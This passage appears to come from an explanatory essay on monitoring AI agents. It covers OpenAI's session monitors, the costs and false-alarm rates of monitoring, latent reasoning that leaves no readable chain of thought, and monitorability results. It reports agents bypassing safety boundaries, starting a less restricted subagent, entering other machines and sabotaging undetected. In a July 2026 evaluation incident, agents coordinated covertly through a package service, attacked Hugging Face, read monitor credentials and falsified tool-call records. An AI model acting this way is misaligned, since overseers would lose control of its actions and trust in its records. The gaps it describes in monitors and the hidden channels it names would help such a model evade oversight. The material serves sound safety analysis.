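Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, retrained the model, and gave users a better view of long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

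The ability to pause a session is a clear advance over the March monitor, which could only report a session after it had finished. But the user makes the final decision, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue. Users may pay more attention to a rare pause that concerns a whole session than to the fiftieth permission prompt of the day. However, the user, like the agent, wants the task finished, and may not be the right person to give permission when the agent is trying to reach a colleague's files.

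To test the new system, OpenAI recreated a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one situation, the model started another agent with fewer restrictions than the task required. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared, searched its user's other machines, and then tried to enter other employees' machines. In the third, its commands kept hanging, and it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine.

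The low ratings partly reflect luck or other protections. The model failed to get into the colleagues' machines, and the last command timed out before it took effect. The monitor missed all three actions, and two of them could have done more damage under slightly different circumstances.

OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it tested or what share of actions the monitor caught, and a small set can't establish a low miss rate. The situations also came from incidents that OpenAI had studied while building the safeguards. A fairer test would use incidents the developers had not seen, as Apollo's second set of attacks did for auto mode. The model also may not have repeated its earlier behaviour, because its choices vary from run to run and OpenAI could not recreate every environment exactly. A replay with no alert could therefore mean that the model had behaved well that time. The test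 included only situations where the model had misbehaved, so it could not show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research later found that the review of coding agents had gaps in months that overlap with this period. If those gaps affected the long-running model's sessions, some of its behaviour would have gone unobserved.

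In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution. In his view, a model that circumvents its instructions whenever this helps with the task is fundamentally misaligned and will get better at circumventing them, and patching each new symptom does not fix the underlying misalignment.

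OpenAI did try to address one cause, which was that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions. It found that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Poor memory might explain why the model submitted its contest entry publicly after the user had told it to use Slack. It doesn't explain why the model searched for private solutions, since the model knew about the check and described its attempts to get around it. There, thezvi's criticism is hard to dismiss. But it is an argument for better training as well as monitoring, and OpenAI needed some protection while it worked on the training.

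### The cost of reading everything

The rule against uploads needs to store only a single "yes" or "no". A language model has to read the session itself, which takes a lot of computation if it reads often. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and each adds 500 tokens to the session. A monitor that reads the finished session once processes 500,000 tokens. If it rereads everything from the start before every call, it processes about 250 million. Rereading after every hundredth call reduces this to 2.75 million, but leaves up to 99 calls unchecked between readings. Software can reuse some of the computation for text a model has already processed, so the real differences would be smaller.

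OpenAI reduces the computing that monitoring requires by using small checks to decide where to apply larger ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company ran small classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models under review. Anthropic saves money on part of its internal traffic by reviewing only a random 0.2%, according to Diario TI, so a single bad session in that traffic has a one in 500 chance of review.

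Long sessions also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agent then summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary, which may omit the step that explains a later one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI's system dealt with this by late October. A model reviews an internal coding agent's recent activity whenever the agent finishes a turn or summarises its work. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the transcripts from before and after each summary to reconstruct the sequence. Because a single turn can last for hours, OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

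Even then, a warning may not stop the agent quickly. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a serious violation within another 30. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after the concern arose, about as long as the contest model needed to leave its sandbox. NDTV Profit reports that urgent alerts now typically reach staff within 15 minutes where OpenAI has turned on paging, and that some critical alerts pause the work automatically. But Diario TI reports that, as of late October, OpenAI had turned paging off for internal coding agents, so staff might not see a serious alert about one of them until they checked.

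In November, the Russian-language outlet The Insider reported on Control Room, a service that must approve each request to run a model in OpenAI's research systems (*OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). Once a person or a monitor decides to intervene, the model stops within 35 seconds, which is much less time than the decision takes. If Control Room itself fails, the models it covers cannot run, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default.

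Automatic pauses save time but also interrupt harmless work. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less, though it has not published a false-positive rate. Even a low rate is noticeable in long sessions. A monitor that checks a week-long session every 30 minutes makes 336 checks. If 1% of checks give a false positive and errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless pause is about 97%. At 0.1%, it is still about 29%. A developer at the screen can dismiss such a pause in a minute, but an agent that stops on Friday evening may sit idle all weekend.

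## Reasoning that is not written down

OpenAI's session monitors can read an agent's chain of thought as well as its tool calls only because the model reasons in words. A model can also reason in its internal numerical states, which researchers call latent reasoning, and this leaves no text for a monitor to read. The tool call stays visible because the harness needs a tool name and arguments to run a tool. But the monitor loses the written evidence of purpose that helps it interpret an ambiguous call, and the agent can do more planning between visible steps.

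A model that still writes out its reasoning may also leave out more of what matters. By late 2026, there was much stronger evidence of this in deployed models than of fully latent reasoning.

### The same deletion with and without readable reasoning

Suppose the disk on the shop's server is nearly full and an employee asks the agent to free some space. The agent requests this command:

```
rm exports/orders_march.csv
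```

Before the call, the agent might write that the archive holds an identical copy of the file. Or it might write that the March orders don't match the refunds it issued, and that nobody will notice once the file is gone. A monitor that reads this text can allow the harmless deletion and block the cover-up. If the agent reasons latently, the monitor receives only the command, which is the same in both cases.

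The monitor can still look for the copy in the archive and block the command if there isn't one. If there is, the deletion destroys nothing, whatever the motive. Checking is also safer than taking the agent's word, because the agent could be mistaken or lying. But the check doesn't show why the agent chose that file. After a cover-up, the shop would want to examine every refund the agent had issued, whereas after an honest mistake it would only need to restore the file.

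OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment and observed whether it attacked systems outside the exercise. Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its chain of thought shows that it had recognised the messages as automated. A reviewer who read only the actions might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood the messages.

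Written reasoning can also give an early warning. In the earlier customer file example, the agent reads the file, compresses it and uploads it. If it writes down this plan before the first call, a monitor can step in two calls before the leak. If the plan is latent, the monitor may have no sign of it until the upload. The rule that blocks uploads after the agent has read the file works equally well in both cases, because it does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

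### Coconut: a hidden state as the next input

An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The model uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one token, which becomes its next input. A single pass allows a limited amount of computation, so a model solves a hard problem by writing down an intermediate result and continuing from there (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

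Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the writing. Their method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), uses the hidden state itself as the next input:

```
ordinary step:   x(t) = a token chosen using W·h(t)
                 e(t+1) = E[x(t)]

Coconut step:    e(t+1) = h(t)
```

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t and e(t+1) is the next input. W turns a hidden state into a score for each token, and E is a table that gives each token its own list of numbers.

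Choosing a token discards much of the information in the hidden state, because a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Hao and colleagues found that one hidden state could represent several possible next steps at once. A model reasoning in hidden states could therefore explore several branches of a logic puzzle together, whereas a model that reasons in words has to commit to one and may have to go back.

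A model needs special training to work this way. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Coconut's training as a series of stages. If an example has three written steps, the model first learns to solve it with all three. The developers then replace the steps with latent states, one at a time, until the model writes only its answer.

Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut outperformed written reasoning on certain logical tasks that require a lot of search, with a better balance between accuracy and the amount of computation used. They did not claim this advantage for reasoning in general.

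A later method, SoftThinking, feeds back a mixture of tokens weighted by their probabilities, so a monitor could at least list the tokens with the largest weights. Coconut's hidden state can't be listed this way, because it doesn't have to correspond to any combination of words.

### Recurrent depth: repeated layers

Geiping and colleagues took a different approach in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model repeats some of its middle layers before it produces each token:

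1. The initial layers turn the input into a hidden state.
2. A block of layers processes this state, and its output goes back into the same block. This happens T times.
3. The final layers turn the result into the next token.

The effective depth is the number of layers that a token passes through in total:

```
effective depth = fixed layers + T × layers in the repeated block
```

Some looped models repeat the whole stack of layers. One version of Ouro, an open model family from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times by default, for an effective depth of 192. Running them eight times would increase the depth to 384 without adding parameters. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that repeating layers also keeps the context the same length, while written reasoning makes it longer.

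Geiping and colleagues trained one model at scale, which they called a proof of concept, and found that additional loops dramatically improved its performance on reasoning tasks. The model was weak by 2026 standards. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tried it for *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, but it reasoned poorly and rarely made good use of a hint, so they based their main experiments on Ouro.

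A looped model still produces a token after each set of loops, so it can write a chain of thought like any other model, whereas Coconut can take many latent steps in a row without producing any text. The number of loops, T, limits how much a looped model can compute between two tokens. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the effective depth allows, the model has to write some of its reasoning down.

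### Whether more loops make reasoning harder to monitor

Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the number of loops in the same model. In five of their eight tasks, the user's message included a correct guess at the answer. A monitor then read the chain of thought and judged whether the model had acknowledged the guess and relied on it.

A model may also find the right answer without the guess, so it would be unfair to expect an acknowledgement every time. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the smallest share of correct answers that must be due to the guess:

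```
R = (success rate with the guess − success rate without it)
    / success rate with the guess

score = share of correct answers in which the monitor detects reliance / R,
        limited to 1
```

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the guess and 40% without it. Then R is 0.5, which means at least half of its correct answers depend on the guess. If the monitor detects reliance in 30% of all the correct answers, the score is 0.6.

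Wang and colleagues also tested versions where they told the model to conceal the guess. Under one of these instructions, doubling the loops in the smaller Ouro model from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. The model solved about as many problems as before, so the drop was not simply due to the model breaking down.

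When Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that the looped ones were less monitorable overall. That comparison is less controlled, because the models also differed in training. Both Ouro models are very small by commercial standards, at 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and the largest drops occurred at twice the default number of loops. The results are a reason to test looped models under pressure, but they don't show what would happen in a frontier model.

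### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it. According to Hashim, he replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A week later, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

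If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on long problems. Writing a chain of thought of a thousand tokens runs a model through its layers a thousand times, and doubling the depth of each pass is far from enough to replace those passes. No deployed frontier model is publicly known to do most of its reasoning latently, and Astra, the nearest case, still writes a chain of thought.

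Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that several researchers were more worried about the precedent than about Astra, and expected other companies to adopt the technique and take it further. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do so. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on copied chains of thought.

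### Agents that exchange internal states

One model can also pass its internal states to another. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* describes SoftCoT, a 2025 method in which a small assistant model produces numerical "soft thoughts" about a question without having to put them into words. A trained component translates them into the main model's internal format, and the main model continues from there.

If agents communicated this way, a monitor would lose the messages between them as well as their private chains of thought. When Claude delegates a task to a subagent, auto mode's classifier compares the instruction with what the user asked for. If the instruction were a list of numbers, the classifier could not make that comparison. The harness could log the numbers, but a reviewer could not read them.

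The subagent's own tool calls would still have to be in ordinary text, because a billing system requires an account number and an amount. A developer can also keep the delegation readable by having the harness accept only text between agents. This would be somewhat less efficient, but the developer wouldn't need to change how either agent reasons.

### How OpenAI measures written reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (July 2025) argued that monitors can look for an intent to misbehave in a model's readable chain of thought, though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They described this opportunity as new but fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. According to Hashim, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the paper.

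Korbak and colleagues also distinguished two reasons why a model might write down its reasoning, as *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) explains. The model may be unable to solve the task otherwise, or it may merely tend to write. Monitors can rely more on the need to write than on the tendency, which training could easily change, but the need shrinks as models learn to do more in a single pass. In April 2026, *The Depth Ceiling* reported that models of the time had great difficulty planning many steps ahead without writing, and treated this difficulty as a safety margin for monitors.

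OpenAI had begun to measure the problem in December 2025. In its tests, a model performs a task and a second model answers a question about what it did. The tests are of three kinds:

- The researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- The task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
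- The researchers can verify some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 80% and correctly passes 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data and the code for the score in April 2026, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. Monitors generally did better when models wrote longer chains of thought.

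A related test measures whether a model can control the form of its reasoning on request, for example by writing only in lowercase. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, published in March 2026, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

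### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases where the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In March, an OpenAI researcher had defended the company's internal monitor partly by pointing out that models had little control over their reasoning. That argument is much weaker for Astra.

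OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra's monitorability had decreased. The system card reports tests under two conditions. In ordinary tests, nobody encouraged Astra to avoid detection, and the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor could read, besides the task | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower scores at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
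| Actions and outputs only | Higher scores |
| Both | Generally lower scores |

Most of the decline in the first row occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought. Some were empty or nearly empty, and a monitor can't find evidence that was never written down. But on two of the tests, including one about destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning gave a plausible independent justification for a choice that the researchers' intervention had influenced. In the file deletion example, the agent would write only about disk space when something else had affected its decision.

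The better scores for actions are partly misleading. In two tests, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them, which is a real improvement. In another test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a leak, not because it tried less hard to hide it. Some of the remaining differences came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the adversarial tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in simulated sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk may come mostly from tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

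The number of such tasks has grown. When OpenAI switched off Astra's reasoning, the model could do far more than its predecessors, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. AISI's tests suggested that the tasks it could manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured in human working time. The safety margin described in *The Depth Ceiling* has therefore shrunk. Greater depth probably does not explain the whole increase if Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

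OpenAI released Astra anyway mainly because it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's own tests had found that monitors with full access generally do worse on Astra, so some of the difference could be due to violations the monitor missed. For missed violations to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch a violation by Astra as one by GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems unlikely for actions like deleting cloud data, which are visible in the tool calls, so Astra probably did behave better. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

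### Causes and newer results

OpenAI was quite confident that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It was also fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning. Doing so could have taught the model to hide things. Astra's control still increased during reinforcement learning.

On 10 November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models can do more without writing out their reasoning when their base model predicts text better, and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI called measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but still expected the chain of thought to become less useful to monitors as models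 grow more intelligent. In some of the tests, however, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to the business publication Inc. Russia.

Because this problem is linked to text prediction, ordinary progress makes it worse. Developers measure prediction by log-perplexity, the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower values are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to resolve open mathematical problems. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%.

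In December, draganover (2026) collected further evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. The evidence is correlational, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. But lower perplexity is a plausible explanation, since a model that predicts the next token better has often already done some of the work that a weaker model would have to write out.

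In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought in OpenAI's November tests. Monitors that were also given its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Monitors that never read the reasoning

A monitor that doesn't use the agent's reasoning is not directly affected when that reasoning is not written down. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's prose, so it would evaluate the deletion of `orders_march.csv` in the same way. OpenAI's evaluations also indicate that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions without a chain of thought, because the actions are incriminating enough by themselves.

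Reading an agent's reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions, but 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. This result is consistent with Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's prose from its classifier.

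OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. The two models belong to the same family and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily restricted AISI to OpenAI's models for reading full chains of thought, so AISI could not test whether an outside model would have been harder to persuade. Exame gives no false-positive rate, and the extra text may have made the monitor less likely to flag harmless records too.

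In OpenAI's sabotage test, by contrast, a monitor that read everything, including the reasoning, missed almost nothing, although OpenAI had built it for that test and accepted many false alarms in return. Whether the chain of thought helps may depend on how the monitor uses it. A monitor could judge the actions first and then use the reasoning only to raise its level of suspicion. With the March file, it would block the deletion if the reasoning contained a confession, but would not allow it just because the reasoning claimed there was an archive copy.

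Action monitors are weakest when the harm consists of doing a job badly. If an agent deliberately overlooks a flaw in a safety test, its tool calls may look just like those of an agent that missed it. When an agent's reasoning isn't written down, developers of action monitors also lose information that would help them write better rules, because a chain of thought is often the easiest way to find out why an agent misbehaved.

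A chain of thought can be incomplete and still useful. Exame reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. But Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint the model never mentions can still shape the written steps, so a careful reader may find traces of it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the two properties as separate and in need of their own tests.

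### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can limit the depth of their models, avoid architectures like Coconut, and avoid training models on what they write in their chains of thought. Pachocki's reply about Astra's depth suggests that OpenAI has deliberately stayed within a limit. These measures help, but they may not be enough, because Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI believes it avoided direct pressure on the reasoning.

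Another option is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found earlier that such a model can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning, and that it is easier to monitor. But it needs more computing power and time, which is expensive for a company handling millions of requests. A shop might accept the added expense and delay for an agent that pays suppliers, but not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

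A company that accepts this disadvantage alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications, according to Kahn. In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

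Perplexity suits such a limit because a chain of thought makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Developers could still make progress through longer written reasoning, which monitors can read. But companies' figures are hard to compare because each company uses different data and divides text into tokens differently, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal. OpenAI has also said it will not let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It did not publish that limit in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how close the model has come to it.

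### Probes of internal states

A latent thought is still a list of numbers in the developer's computers, and a developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to look for patterns in it. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))
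```

To build a probe for cover-ups, a developer would collect hidden states from runs in which the agent deleted a file to hide something and runs in which it deleted one for a good reason. The developer would then adjust w and b until p was high for the cover-ups and low for the rest. The finished probe could run before a deletion and would need only a fraction of the computing power of a language model.

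*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested how well monitors can detect that a model has relied on a hint, both in models that reason in words and in models that reason latently. Whether latent reasoning was harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitor. On mathematics problems, monitors that read written reasoning could match the probe, because reliance on the hint showed up as a mismatch in the working. Latent models produce no such working. Translating the latent steps into words and training monitors on the translations closed the gap for mathematics but not for general question answering.

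On material unlike the training data, monitorability largely held up for mathematics but declined for question answering. This is a serious limitation for agents because real cover-ups are rare, so a developer would have to train the probe mostly on staged ones. A probe trained on staged refund fraud might not recognise an agent that deletes a log to hide a failed backup, and the developer might not find out until after an incident.

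Probes also raise more false alarms in longer sessions. If a probe checked each of 500,000 tokens and gave a false alarm on 0.01% of them, it would raise about 50 false alarms in one session. Each would need a second check, such as the one OpenAI's automated investigators do.

A shop that uses Astra through OpenAI's interface can't run a probe, because it receives text and tool calls but no hidden states. As with hosted searches, it has to rely on the provider's checks. thezvi reports, however, that in November OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, examine the internals of its models and monitor training runs. In the proposal, Pachocki still describes a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as something developers have yet to build.

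## Actions outside the record: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Most of the monitors described so far depend on a record of what the agent did, such as a tool call, a session or a chain of thought. In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI coordinated where they were not monitored, and some altered the record of their tool calls. Over three days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement a week after the attack ended.

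### The test and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. In each exercise, the agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of text. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They requested software packages from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted for all of them.

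Some of the exercises are probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of them in any of OpenAI's tests, and agents that received one of these often looked for another way to pass. Many found that they could leave each other messages through the package service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

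Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, whereas early press coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The agents already had a way to work out the secret strings, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's scorer did not perform that check, but the agents' mistaken belief that it did gave them a reason to falsify their transcripts.

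### Three weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before and after the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service under heavy agent traffic | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
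| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face |

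None of OpenAI's alerts was about the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert of 19 July. OpenAI made the connection to the attack by comparing findings with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

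On 27 June, the security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, but the staff may have thought that a network scan was normal in a test of hacking skills. After the second alert, staff fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the message board, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

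Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports an even earlier signal from late May, when a team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

On 19 July, during the delay between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluations, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an agent that holds a monitor's credentials is much closer to being able to switch it off.

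### Which monitors were running

OpenAI had other monitors that might have caught the agents earlier, but it was not using them in these evaluations.

| Safeguard | What it inspects | Status in the evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Security monitoring | Network and account activity | On |
| Misalignment monitors | An agent's reasoning, tool calls and results | Off |
| Cyber classifiers | Requests and answers that involve dangerous hacking | Off |
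| Auto-review | Tool calls that need extra permissions, before they run | Off |
| ExploitGym scorer | The string the agent submits | On, but it did not check how the agent had obtained the string |

The misalignment monitors mainly covered employees' coding agents. OpenAI acknowledged that leaving the monitors out of these evaluations was a gap, according to *OpenAI*, a Diario TI article about the company's 29 October post.

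The incident was a failure of complete mediation, since the agents' actions did not pass through the monitors OpenAI already had. Nobody was reviewing the tool calls, so the incident does not show whether reviewing them would have worked.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the cyber classifiers, because a test reveals little about hacking skill if a classifier blocks every attempt. This reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts staff, since it does not interfere with the agent's work. OpenAI relied on the sandbox and its network controls instead of such a monitor, although these agents were in some ways riskier than the ones customers use. Some had far larger reasoning budgets, and OpenAI later found that agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board.

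There was a similar gap during training. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that the research model had increasingly probed its environment when expected tools were missing or broken. In some cases, it had received a reward for completing the task this way, which made the behaviour more likely. A monitor that covered training could have alerted staff at the time.

### Permitted requests with a second use

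The agents were allowed to request packages, and the package service was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. In May, agents built the first message board using only the shared credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A rule that allowed requests to the service would have allowed the messages too.

The same thing could happen with much simpler tools. Suppose the shop has one agent for refunds and another for supplier payments, and both may edit the delivery notes on an order. If the refund agent leaves a request for the payments agent in those notes, the edit looks normal to the monitor, and so does the payments agent opening the order later. Schneider's warning about the many ways to send a message applies here, because any place where one agent can write and another can read may be a channel.

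Such a channel also bypasses delegation checks like the one in auto mode, because agents in the OpenAI evaluations received tasks through the package service. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. To a monitor that read only one recipient's session, that agent would seem to take on a new goal after a package request, without any instruction from the user.

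A monitor that read the chain of thought would have had a much easier job, because agents wrote openly, and often excitedly, about the message board. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" Many also acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

A monitor at the package service could also have detected a pattern not visible in any single session, because requests from all the agents arrived there. The traffic was heavy enough to bring the service down on 4 July. The copy of the main message board that Wijk and colleagues examined contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files.

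Such channels are hard to close one at a time. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research workloads and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make, but within days the agents found another way to leave messages. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment entirely. A developer who needs a shared service could give each agent a separate copy, so that no agent can see what another writes.

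OpenAI also could not count on the agents to report each other. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or another outside party, and none of them did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. A reporting tool might have helped the agents that had no way to report, but it would be a weak safeguard on its own when hundreds of other agents were encouraging participation.

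### False entries in the tool-call record

Wijk and colleagues found small-scale alterations to tool-call records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI states that none of the attempts to manipulate these records that it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors.

The two findings appear to conflict. OpenAI itself had supplied the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues guessed that a grader checking the agents' methods would have used transcripts like these. There are at least two ways in which both could be true:

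- OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a separate record that the agents did not affect.
- OpenAI may have meant that no agent changed a log after it was written. Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of this either. The alterations they found affected what went into the record in the first place.

Neither report confirms either explanation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their assignment did not include checking its claims. The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's monitors would have received the false entries.

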